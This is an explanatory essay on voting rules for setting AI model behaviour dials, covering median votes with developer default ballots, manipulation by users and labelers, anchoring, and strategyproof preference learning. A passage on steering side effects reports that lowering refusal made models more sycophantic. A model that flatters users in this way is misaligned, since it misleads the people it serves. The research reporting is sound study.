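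A user might have such a preference because she does two kinds of work. Fradkin and colleagues estimated a 60% win rate for longer answers, which rose to 66% on prompts that scored one standard deviation higher on one of their measures. Suppose half of a user's prompts call for a length of 1 and half for a length of 9. If each extra point of error annoys her at least as much as the last, a setting of 5 is no worse for her than 1 or 9. But if an answer more than two points off is useless to her, settings of 1 and 9 each work for half of her prompts, and a setting of 5 works for none.

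A developer could test for this by asking users to try a low, a middle and a high setting and then rank them. Anyone who ranks the middle setting last does not have single-peaked preferences. If people ranked at random, a third of them would rank it last, so the actual share would have to be far lower before the developer relied on the median's guarantee.

### Two measures of exposure

Two papers on voting in general give opposite answers on whether default ballots make misreporting more or less of a problem if some users have two peaks. The figures below apply the papers' formulas to the nine users.

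Arribillaga and Massó compare rules by identifying the preferences with which a user could ever gain by misreporting. A preference qualifies even if the user would gain in only one situation, however unlikely. One rule is more manipulable than another if every preference that qualifies under the other also qualifies under it, along with at least one more.

They prove that only the two lowest and the two highest of a median rule's n + 1 fixed ballots matter for this comparison. With four default ballots at 7, the two lowest are still at 0 and the two highest at 10, as under the plain median, so the preferences that let a user gain by lying are exactly the same. That set of preferences shrinks only with eight default ballots, as in the target rule.

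It shrinks because a user's ranking of values that can't result from her honest report no longer matters. Under the target rule with a target of 7, a user who honestly reports 1 gets a value from 1 to 7. She can therefore rank 8, 9 and 10 in any order and still have no reason to lie, as long as she likes none of them better than 7. A user whose peak is 7 gets 7 by reporting it, so she never has a reason to lie, whatever her other preferences.

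But the target rule does not protect against the user who likes 1 best and prefers 6 to 4. If the other eight users all wanted 4, this user would get 4 by reporting honestly and 6 by reporting 6. The target rule makes preferences harmless when their dips are in other parts of the dial.

Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, asks instead how much a user has to know before she can lie without risk. A lie is safe if, given the reports she knows, it can never leave her worse off than honesty and might leave her better off. For median rules with n − 1 fixed ballots, the number of other users' reports she must know is

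1 + the smaller of the numbers of fixed ballots at the two ends of the dial.

With nine users, the plain median has four fixed ballots at each end, so the number is 5. If four of these eight are default ballots at 7, two remain at each end and the number falls to 3. If all eight are default ballots, it falls to 1.

In Yoshimura's proof, one user likes 0 best and 10 second, and otherwise prefers higher values to lower ones. Her only reason to report 0 is the chance of getting it. With four default ballots, the dial goes to 0 only if seven of the thirteen ballots are at 0. If she knows that three other users have reported more than 0, she can safely report 10, because at most six ballots, including hers, could be at 0. Under the plain median, she would need to know of five such reports, and under the target rule only one.

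The measures disagree because default ballots limit what a single report can change. This means fewer preferences can make a lie profitable, which is an improvement by Arribillaga and Massó's measure. But a lie also has fewer ways to backfire, which makes it safer. Yoshimura studies rules that treat users alike, choose a unanimous favorite, and keep the chosen value when another user switches her report to it. He proves that no such rule can require a liar to know more than half of the users' reports, rounded up. With an odd number of users, the plain median is the only median rule that reaches this limit.

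For a large anonymous user base, neither measure is much use for comparing moderate default weights. With 1,001 users, the set of preferences that permit a profitable lie is as large with 998 default ballots as with none. It shrinks only at 1,000 default ballots, when the dial will hardly ever move. By Yoshimura's measure, a user would need to know 501 reports with no default ballots, 451 with 100 and 401 with 200. Hardly anyone could learn that many anonymous votes, so the differences have little practical effect. Yoshimura's measure matters more in a team of nine, where a user could easily learn three colleagues' views.

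A user may also be willing to lie without being certain. If 1,001 people voted last year and the result was 4, she can be almost sure that this year's result won't be 0, even without knowing any of this year's ballots. The main protection in a large group is that one ballot seldom changes the result much, but an organized group can get around that.

### Obvious lies and organized groups

A voter can spot some profitable lies without knowing how others vote. *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules* (Arribillaga and Bonifacio, 2022) uses Troyan and Morrill's definition, under which a profitable lie is obvious if its best possible result is better than the best from voting honestly, or its worst possible result is better than the worst from voting honestly.

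Under the target rule with a target of 7, a user who likes 0 best and 5 least can improve her worst possible result by misreporting. Reporting 0 could produce any result from 0 to 7, including 5, while reporting 7 guarantees 7. With six or fewer default ballots, every value remains possible whatever she reports, so lying cannot improve her worst possible result.

Arribillaga and Bonifacio prove that a median rule has no obvious lies exactly when the lowest of its n − 1 fixed ballots is at the bottom of the dial or one step above, and the highest is at the top or one step below. On a dial with whole-number values, the target rule at 7 doesn't meet this condition. On a three-level control such as ChatGPT's warmth setting, a target rule at the middle level does, because the middle is one step from both ends.

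Arribillaga and colleagues extend the idea to groups whose members coordinate their reports and must all gain from doing so. Suppose there are four default ballots at 7 and nine users, three of whom like 0 best and 5 least. If those three all report 10, seven of the thirteen ballots are at 7 or higher, so the result cannot fall below 7, whatever the other six users do. That rules out 5, which was possible if the three reported honestly. The default ballots let a small group secure the default as a fallback. Without them, it would take five of the nine users to guarantee a result of 7 or more.

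| Default ballots at 7 | Preferences that ever permit a profitable lie | Reports a user must know to lie safely | Largest group size with no obvious lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Largest possible set | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | Same set | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Same set | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | Same set | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | Smaller set | 1 | 0 |

With 1,001 users, the largest protected group has 500 members under the plain median and 450 with 100 default ballots, so a modest default weight only slightly weakens protection against obvious lies. Smaller groups can still gain if they can predict fairly well how everyone else will vote. This requires members with two-peaked preferences, because users with single peaks can't all gain by misreporting together.

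### Defaults computed from the ballots

Even users with single-peaked preferences can gain by lying if the developer computes the default from the same reports it counts. A developer might do this in good faith, to avoid imposing its own view.

Suppose three users have peaks 2, 5 and 9, and the developer places two default ballots at the average of their reports, 5.33. The five ballots are 2, 5, 5.33, 5.33 and 9, so the result is 5.33. If the third user reports 10, the average and the result both rise to 5.67. If the first user instead reports 0, both fall to 4.67.

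This rule takes a median, but it always returns the average of the users' reports. With three users, two default ballots placed at the average keep the dial there unless all three reports are above it or all three are below it, which is impossible. The nine users would also get their average, 4.67, with two default ballots placed there. Users therefore have the same reason to exaggerate as under any other averaging rule.

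Some defaults computed from users' reports give users with single-peaked preferences no reason to lie. For example, if the developer places two default ballots at the seventh-lowest of nine reports, the result is always the sixth-lowest report. By Moulin's theorem, the test is whether the developer could rewrite the whole procedure as a median with fixed ballots. This is possible for a procedure that takes the sixth-lowest report, but not for one that takes the average.

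A developer that wants users to choose the default could also draw a random panel, use the panel's median as the default, and let everyone else vote. As in any median vote, a panelist who reports honestly brings the default as close to her peak as she can. Moving the default further away could not improve the final result for her, so she has no reason to lie.

### Carrying the last result forward

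A developer that holds a vote every year could use each result as the next year's default. The default then depends on earlier ballots but not on current ones. A user might still wonder whether to lie this year to get a better default next year.

If her peak stays the same and other users don't react to past results, lying gains her nothing in any year. Suppose this year's default is at or above her peak after honest reporting, and would have been higher still if she had lied last year. This year's honest result then falls into one of three cases.

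- If it equals her peak, she can't do better.
- If it is above her peak, the higher default would have given the same result or a higher one, and another lie could only raise it further.
- If it is below her peak, the default ballots are already above the result, so moving them higher would have changed nothing. Another lie could only lower the result further from her peak.

So if she reports honestly, this year's result, which becomes next year's default, again lies between her peak and the result lying would have produced, or equals one of them. The same reasoning applies every later year, and in reverse for a default below her peak. It holds even if the other users' peaks change over the years, provided earlier results don't cause the changes.

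The argument fails if she expects her own peak to change. With two default ballots at 7, the median is 6 if all nine users report honestly. Suppose the user whose peak is 6 is about to start a job in which she will want 9. If she reports 6 this year, the dial moves to 6 and stays there next year, even though she then reports 9. If she reports 9 this year, the dial stays at 7 this year and in later years. Misreporting therefore puts the dial one point further from her peak this year and one point closer in every later year.

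It also fails if other people react. Suppose two silent users with peak 3 put up with a setting of 6 but would start voting if they had to live with 7. If everyone votes honestly, the dial goes to 6 and stays there. The user with peak 4 could instead report 10, which keeps the dial at 7 this year and brings in the two silent users. The next year there are eleven voters and two default ballots at 7, and the median is 4, which is what she wants. This takes unusual foresight, but a campaign organizer might well calculate that a bad year would bring out more supporters.

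### Defaults that change users' peaks

A displayed default may also change what users want, or what they think they want. Strategyproofness does not prevent this, because it concerns only how users report their existing peaks. If seeing a default of 7 moves a user's peak from 4 to 4.6, her honest report is 4.6.

People's estimates tend to shift toward a number they see first, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In a 1974 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number before estimating what percentage of United Nations countries were African. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65.

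That question had a correct answer, while a dial setting is mostly a matter of taste. The evidence on whether arbitrary numbers influence tastes is mixed. In 2003, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported that people offered far more for ordinary goods if their Social Security numbers ended in high digits. But when Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the test in 2012, they found very weak effects. Few people know how a model set to 4 on a refusal dial would behave, so they may rely on a displayed number more than they would when pricing a familiar product, but this is a guess.

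*Let Them Down Easy!* gives more direct evidence about chatbots. It suggests that what models do shapes what users think models should do. It also found that how well a response matched participants' expectations explained more of the variation in their reactions than anything else the study measured. However, participants reported this match only after reading the response, so liking a response may have made it seem more expected.

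Suppose displaying a default of 7 moves everyone's peak a fifth of the way toward it. The nine users' peaks become 2.2, 3, 3, 3.8, 4.6, 6.2, 7, 7.8 and 8.6, and their plain median rises from 4 to 4.6. This 0.6-point rise is smaller than the two-point rise from adding two default ballots. But the default weight does not limit the effect of anchoring. If all nine users wanted 4, even eight default ballots at 7 would leave the dial at 4, while anchoring would still move it to 4.6.

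Anchoring also gives the developer a reason to exaggerate. Without anchoring, a developer that wants 7 does best to set the default at 7. If users' peaks move a fifth of the way toward the displayed default, the median is 6.2 when the developer sets the default and its two ballots at 7, but 6.8 when it sets them at 10. Users would then have less reason to believe that the default is what the developer wants.

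This influence is sometimes reasonable. If the developer chose 7 after careful testing, it may make sense for a user who knows little about the risks to move toward it. She should not move toward a number she knows is arbitrary, so a developer could compare how far people move when they learn where the number came from.

To measure the effect, the developer could show different users different numbers at random. If the median report was 4.2 among people who saw 4 and 5 among people who saw 8, a four-point difference in the number shown would have moved reports by 0.8 points, or a fifth of that difference. But using this estimate to correct the ballots would reward misreporting. For example, the developer might count a 5 from someone who saw 8 as 4.25, which is what she would have wanted without the anchor. If she now wants 5, she would do better to report 5.6, which the developer would correct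 to 5.

It would be simpler to collect the ballots before announcing the default, and to show voters sample answers at several settings so that they know what the numbers mean. The default ballots can still count, as long as the developer fixes them beforehand and can prove it later, for instance by leaving them with an outside auditor. This won't help with users who have already spent a year with the model at 7, but the developer could offer them a few days at other settings before the vote.

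## Several dials at once

People who share one setting for a model's refusal strictness usually share one for its verbosity too, and perhaps for its warmth and thinking time. The simplest way to choose all of these is to hold a separate vote on each dial, with its own default and fixed ballots. Each user reports one peak per dial, and the developer takes the median on each.

Suppose the nine users with strictness peaks 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9 have, in the same order, verbosity peaks 3, 8, 2, 7, 1, 8, 3, 6 and 9. The plain medians are 4 for strictness and 6 for verbosity. A developer with safety evidence about refusals but no special knowledge about length could add two default ballots at 7 on strictness and none on verbosity. The strictness setting would then rise to 6, and verbosity would stay at 6.

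### When separate votes keep users honest

Honest reporting is still best if a user's preference on each dial has a single peak when the other dials are held still, and that peak stays in the same place wherever the other dials are set. Barberà, Massó and Neme (1999) show in *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes* that these two conditions describe the version of single-peakedness for several dials that Barberà and colleagues used in 1993.

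The argument for a single dial also applies to several, because a voter's false report never moves any dial closer to her peak. If it moves at least one dial away, she is worse off. How much she minds a setting on one dial can depend on the other dials, as long as her favorite setting doesn't. For example, she may mind an overly strict model more when its answers are long.

*Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters* (Border and Jordan 1981; journal version 1983) proves that, under two assumptions, every strategyproof rule consists of a separate vote on each dial, and each result depends only on users' peaks for that dial. The assumptions are that a user's ranking of the values on one dial never depends on the settings of the others, and that the rule picks any combination that is everyone's favorite. So a developer could not, for instance, add default ballots on strictness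 whenever users vote for long answers and keep the rule strategyproof.

### When one dial affects the best value on another

*Aggregation* warns that people's preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness may not separate like this, because a very helpful answer may carry some risk of harm. Strictness and verbosity could interact too. Suppose the user with peak 9 on both dials trusts a strict model enough to read its long answers, but wants a lax model to give short answers she can check. She always wants strictness at 9, but her preferred verbosity equals whatever strictness she gets.

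Without default ballots, if she honestly reports 9 for both dials, the medians are 4 for strictness and 6 for verbosity. She can't raise the strictness, and at a strictness of 4 she wants a verbosity of 4. If she reports 4 for verbosity instead of 9, the median falls from 6 to 4.

Whether she gains by lying about length depends on the default for strictness. If two default ballots set strictness at 7, the result for strictness is 6. She then wants a length of 6, and an honest report gives it to her. So she has to guess one result before deciding what to report for the other.

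The developer could hold the strictness vote first and announce the result before asking about length. Users could then answer the length question honestly, but some might not vote honestly on strictness. A user who likes strict models but cares most about short answers might expect the others to vote for long answers if the model is strict. She would then have a reason to vote for a laxer model than she wants.

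Border and Jordan proved that even slight interactions can leave dictatorship as the only strategyproof rule, if the rule must respect unanimity and work for all preferences of a certain smooth kind. To see why, suppose an operator controls strictness and an employee controls length. The operator wants a strictness of 4 when the length is 5, and 0.2 points more for every extra point of length. A strategyproof rule has to give her the strictness she prefers at the length the employee chose, because otherwise she could get it by misreporting.

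The employee wants a strictness of 7 and a length of 5, and judges results by the sum of their squared distances from those values. If she reports honestly, she gets 4 and 5, for a total of 9. If she reports a length of 5.5, the operator's best strictness rises to 4.1 and the total falls to 8.66. She gains by lying about length, the dial she controls, because changing it also changes strictness.

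That gain is small because the interaction is small, and a developer could reasonably accept it. Strong interactions are more worrying, but if most users' preferences interact in the same way, the developer may be able to redefine the dials. For example, if everyone wants length to rise one point for each point of strictness, users could vote on strictness and on the difference between length and strictness.

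### Combinations that everyone would trade

Separate medians can also leave every user worse off than some other combination would, even when preferences don't interact. Suppose three users vote on strictness, verbosity and warmth, and their peaks are (8, 2, 2), (2, 8, 2) and (2, 2, 8). The medians are 2, 2 and 2, so each user gets her favorite value on two dials and is six points away on the other. If each user minds a point on that dial more than twice as much as a point on either of the others, all three would prefer a setting of 4 on every dial. No strategyproof rule that counts the dials separately can take such trades into account.

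With two dials and an odd number of users, plain medians avoid this problem. Moving a dial off its median helps fewer than half of the users on that dial. If both dials move, at least one user gains from neither move and would object to the change.

Default ballots remove that protection. Suppose the default is 7 on both dials, with two default ballots on each. Five of nine users want a strictness of 2 and a verbosity of 7, and the other four want a strictness of 7 and a verbosity of 2. Changing either dial takes six users, so both stay at 7. If each user cares even slightly more about the dial she wants to change than about the other, all nine would prefer 5 on both dials to 7 on both. Without the default ballots, strictness would be 2 and verbosity 7, exactly what five users want.

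### Combinations the developer cannot build

Some combinations of settings may be impossible. Suppose thinking time and answer length draw on the same computing budget, so their settings can total at most 8. Three users want thinking time and length set to 5 and 2, 4 and 2, and 2 and 5, all of which are possible. If the developer takes the median preferred setting for thinking time and the highest for length, it gets 4 and 5, which is over budget. This example is rescaled from *Strategy-Proof Voting on Compact Ranges* (Barberà, Massó and Serizawa, 1998).

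The developer could reduce both dials equally until they fit, but a user could then gain by misreporting what she wants. With honest votes, the reduction gives 3.5 for thinking time and 4.5 for length. Suppose the user who wants 4 for thinking time and 2 for length reports 5 for thinking time instead. The votes then give 5 and 5, and the developer cuts them to 4 and 4. She gets exactly the thinking time she wants and a length closer to her preference.

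Barberà, Massó and Neme (1997) studied this problem for finite lists of options in *Voting under constraints*, and the 1998 paper extended the analysis to continuous dials. In both cases, a strategyproof rule still has to use medians with fixed ballots, or versions of them that give voters unequal power. It must also meet an "intersection property", which requires enough overlap between the groups of users who can move each dial that the separate results always form an allowed combination.

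For a shared budget, the condition takes a simple form. Suppose a dial can rise to a value only if at least Q of the n users want that value or more. With m dials, the combination always fits the budget if

mQ > (m − 1)n.

At most n − Q users asked for less than the result on any one dial. If the condition holds, fewer than n users asked for less than the result on at least one dial. So some user asked for at least as much as the result on every dial. Her combination fits the budget, so the result does too.

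A quota above a simple majority is the same as adding default ballots at 0. The table shows how many default ballots would be needed on each dial with nine users.

| Dials sharing the budget | Users needed to raise a dial | Default ballots at 0 on each dial |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 of 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 of 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 of 9 | 6 |
| 9 | 9 of 9 | 8 |

This reason for default ballots doesn't depend on the developer's taste, but it supports only a default at a dial's lowest setting. It also assumes that every user's favorite combination is possible, which is doubtful under a computing budget because many users would like both long thinking and long answers.

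The 1998 paper also describes a more flexible design. The developer chooses a range in which every combination of settings works, say up to 4 on each of the two dials. The developer can use any fixed ballots inside that range, as long as a dial leaves the range only when all users want it to.

### Side effects between behaviors

A model's behaviors may interact even if users' preferences don't. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) told eight models to adopt one of 13 styles, such as friendly or professional. Another model compared each answer with one written without the instruction and judged which showed more of each style. If an instruction had no effect on another style, the styled answer should have won about 50% of the comparisons for that other style. The win rate differed from 50% by 16.6 percentage points on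 average. In 56% of the pairs of styles, the difference was statistically significant and at least ten points.

Asking for friendliness made everyday conversation less professional in six of the eight models. The researchers also tried to undo selected side effects with further prompts, two kinds of training, and steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it writes. These methods often moved the affected style in the intended direction but commonly weakened the requested style. The study held answer length fixed, so it cannot show whether asking for a style also makes answers longer.

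*SteeringSafety* (2025) found that steering models to refuse less also changed their other behavior, most consistently by worsening their social behavior, including sycophancy. Reasoning held up well, while the effects on moral judgment and political views differed between models. A vote to lower strictness might therefore also make a model more flattering, even though nobody voted for that change.

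Steering can also overshoot. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that a model steered away from sycophancy became reluctant to affirm even an elementary mathematical truth. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) links cases where steering did harm to shifts in related behaviors such as speculation and overclaiming.

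But some behaviors are easier to change separately than one might expect. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that steering could change sycophantic agreement with almost no effect on genuine agreement, and that steering either kind of agreement did not affect praise. A developer therefore has to test each pair of dials on each model.

Side effects matter for the vote because they can make a user's best setting on one dial depend on the setting of another, even when her wishes about the two behaviors are separate. Suppose each extra point of warmth reduces the share of risky requests the model declines as much as lowering strictness by half a point would. If the vote raises warmth by two points, a user who wants the behavior that a strictness setting of 6 used to produce now needs a setting of 7.

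The developer can avoid this by holding votes on measured behavior, such as the refusal rate on a fixed set of requests, and then adjusting all the controls together to match the voted results. If no adjustment can match them all, the problem of impossible combinations returns.

### Medians of learned preferences

Most people who influence a model's behavior never set a dial. They compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model on their choices. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a median rule for this setting, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the value that makes the observed data most probable.)

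They assume that each labeler scores an answer by adding up its known features, such as caution and length, with her own weight on each. When she compares two answers with scores r₁ and r₂, she picks the first with probability

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).

The method then has four steps.

1. For each labeler separately, it finds the weights that best explain her choices.
2. It builds a confidence set around those weights, which is a region that very probably contains the true ones.
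3. It takes the median weight on each feature across labelers, and does this for every combination of weights in their confidence sets. The result is a set of possible medians.
4. It scores each way the model could behave by the worst case in that set, and chooses the behavior with the best worst case.

Suppose three labelers have estimated weights of −1, 2 and 3 on caution, and 4, 1 and −2 on length. The medians are 2 and 1. If each weight could be off by 0.5, the median for caution is between 1.5 and 2.5, and the median for length is between 0.5 and 1.5. Both ranges are entirely positive, so the model should be as cautious, and its answers as long, as possible.

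This is quite different from a median of peaks, because with fixed weights each labeler wants as much or as little of a feature as possible, never a moderate amount. In effect, the rule decides the direction of each feature by majority vote. A developer could let labelers prefer a middle length by adding squared length as a second feature, but that would break the assumption that the model can reach every combination of average feature values within a box. That assumption rules out the impossible combinations described above.

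The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in estimating the weights can shift the median and give a labeler some room to gain. If each labeler judges t pairs and there are f features, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with high probability her gain from misreporting is at most roughly proportional to

κ√(f/t),

where κ is larger when her comparisons tell the developer less about some of the ways the model might behave. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit, if they cover the features equally well.

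The cost in performance has two parts. With q labelers, the average labeler's loss compared with the best possible model is at most roughly proportional to

√(f/q) + κ*q√(f/t),

where κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best model's behavior. The first part comes from using a median instead of an average, and shrinks as labelers join because the median settles near the average. It would not do so in a lopsided group. If 60% of labelers give length a weight of 1 and the rest give it −5, the median favors length however many join, while the average is −1.4. The second part grows with the number of labelers, so doubling them takes four times as many comparisons from each to keep it level.

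These drawbacks look more acceptable when compared with the alternatives. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single strategic labeler can make one existing method's results almost arbitrarily bad. They also show that without the box assumption, any exactly strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/q of the best possible total benefit.

The rule contains no ballots for the developer. Its closest thing to a default applies when the median's sign is uncertain. If the median weight on length could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.7, the cautious choice in this simple example is the length that the developer coded as zero. This fallback loses its influence as more comparisons settle the sign. A developer could add real default ballots by including imaginary labelers with fixed weights, though Kleine Buening and colleagues do not propose this. The limit on a labeler's gain would still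 apply, because it holds whatever the other labelers report.

### Voting query by query

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) avoid the estimation problem by assuming the developer already has each person's reported weights. They treat each query a model will face as a choice between two answers. The reported weights show which answer each person prefers, and the group votes on every query separately.

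They prove that such a vote is strategyproof if extra support for an answer never makes it less likely and unanimous support makes it certain. A person's total benefit is the sum of her benefits from each query, and her vote on one query affects only that query. Exaggerating doesn't help, because the rule counts only which answer she prefers.

Another strategyproof rule picks one person at random and follows her preferences. If 61 of 101 people prefer the short answer to some query, a majority vote always gives the short one, while random choice gives it about 60% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the developer doesn't need 101 models to do this, because one set of model parameters can give each person the same average benefit as random choice, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

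Both kinds of vote ignore how strongly people feel. Suppose an answer gives 90 people one point each but takes 20 points each from ten others. Random choice gives that answer 90% of the time, although the answer does more harm than good. In the worst case, the loss from random choice has no limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues found no such extreme case in their data on kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving car dilemmas and chatbot answers, but some people were still worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

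They also find that ordinary training on pooled comparisons approaches a strategyproof vote if people always pick the answer they prefer and the training queries match those the model will face. Labelers have more room to exaggerate in Kleine Buening and colleagues' setup, where an honest labeler who slightly prefers one answer picks it only slightly more than half the time. She can overstate her preference by picking it every time.

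Wojtowicz and colleagues do not include a developer default in their voting rules, but their theorem allows one. If 101 people vote on each query, a developer could add 20 default ballots for its preferred answer, and 61 of the people would then have to disagree to overrule it. This default could differ from query to query, unlike the default on a dial.

The paper does use a reference point in a separate set of rules, which maximize total benefit subject to limits on harm. One version forbids any change that leaves anyone worse off than under a reference model, which could be the status quo. That gives each person a veto, much as the target rule does. But these rules depend on how strongly people say they feel, so people may have a reason to exaggerate.

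### Penalties for leaving a reference model

Developers often use a different kind of anchor when they train on comparisons. They reward the model for answers people prefer but penalize it for moving away from a reference model, usually the version before this stage of training. Neither the Pessimistic Median of MLEs nor the query votes need such a penalty.

In the standard form, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to

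(reference probability) × e^(reward/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model gives a short answer 20% of the time and a long one 80% of the time, and people's choices give the short answer a reward one point higher. With β at 1, the trained model gives the short answer about 40% of the time. If the reward difference were two points, it would do so about 65% of the time.

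Unlike a reference penalty, a default ballot stops small majorities from moving the median away from the default at all, while large majorities can outvote it completely. With a reference penalty, any difference in reward moves the model a little, but the reference always keeps some influence. The size of the reward also matters, so people who can make their preferences look stronger can move the model further.

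The two are related, though. On a single dial, the median with k default ballots is the value x that minimizes

|x − p₁| + … + |x − pₙ| + k|x − d|.

The last term penalizes leaving the default. Squaring every distance gives the average of all the ballots, including the k default ballots, instead of the median. The usual penalty in training is closer to the squared version. For example, if answer lengths follow a bell curve of fixed width, that penalty grows with the square of the change in average length.

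*Aggregation* describes a second way the reference model can matter. Direct preference optimization trains on people's comparisons of answers without a separate reward model, and those answers may come from the reference model. Training then favors answers that would often beat the reference model's typical answers, so changing the reference model can change which answers do well even if nobody's preferences change.

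A developer could publish β, but users could not work out from it alone how many of them would have to agree before the model's behavior changed. That number would also depend on how strong their preferences looked in the data and on how often the reference model already behaved as they wanted.
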